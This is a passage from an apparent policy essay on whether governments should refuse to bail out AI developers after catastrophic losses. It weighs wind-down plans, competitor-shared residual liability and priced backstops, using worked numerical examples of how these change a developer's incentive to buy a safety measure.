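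A refusal would work much better on a developer that could pay in full. Suppose such a developer thinks a rescue would absorb three quarters of its $200 billion loss. If it is certain of the rescue, the measure saves it $250 million, which is too little to justify buying the measure. If it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the government will refuse, the saving rises above $500 million and the developer buys the measure. Public pledges against bailouts might therefore be worth making even if most people doubt them.

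Governments find it hard to convince people that they will refuse to rescue an AI developer. But they can help victims without saving the company, and a wind-down plan, like those regulators prepare for large banks, might make this easier. The plan would have to specify who runs the developer's models for hospitals and other essential customers, who guards the models against theft, who pays the security staff, and in what order shareholders and lenders lose their money.

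Officials would still find reasons not to use such a plan. Switzerland had one for Credit Suisse and still chose a rescue. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, suggests that it might be better to keep a developer in business if it were close to a major safety breakthrough, or if its failure would send its staff and technology to less scrupulous companies or foreign rivals. Every large developer could make some version of that argument. A plan could partly address the concern by putting the models in government custody, but it couldn't stop the researchers from leaving. And if the model that caused the disaster had to stay switched off, another company would have no service to take over.

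A refusal would also be easier to keep if the victims had another source of money. Friedman proposes that when a developer can't pay for a catastrophe, its competitors must cover the rest, in shares that depend on how risky each one is. In the worked example, the safety measure would save the competitors $800 million a year, so they would have good reason to press the developer to adopt it or to pay for it themselves. They also understand the technology better than any official or insurer.

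However, Friedman suggests basing the shares on compute, model size and AI revenue, which measure how big a developer is, not how careful it is. The industry may also be too small to bear the loss. Five developers with $40 billion each could pay $200 billion only by using everything they had. The government would then have to choose between rescuing all five and losing them all.

A wind-down plan could also support a priced backstop. Suppose the government covers losses above $40 billion, but everyone expects it to save three quarters of the developer's own money too. The fee then has to reflect more than 56 percent of the change in risk before the developer will buy the safety measure. If the developer expects to lose the full $40 billion, 37.5 percent is enough.
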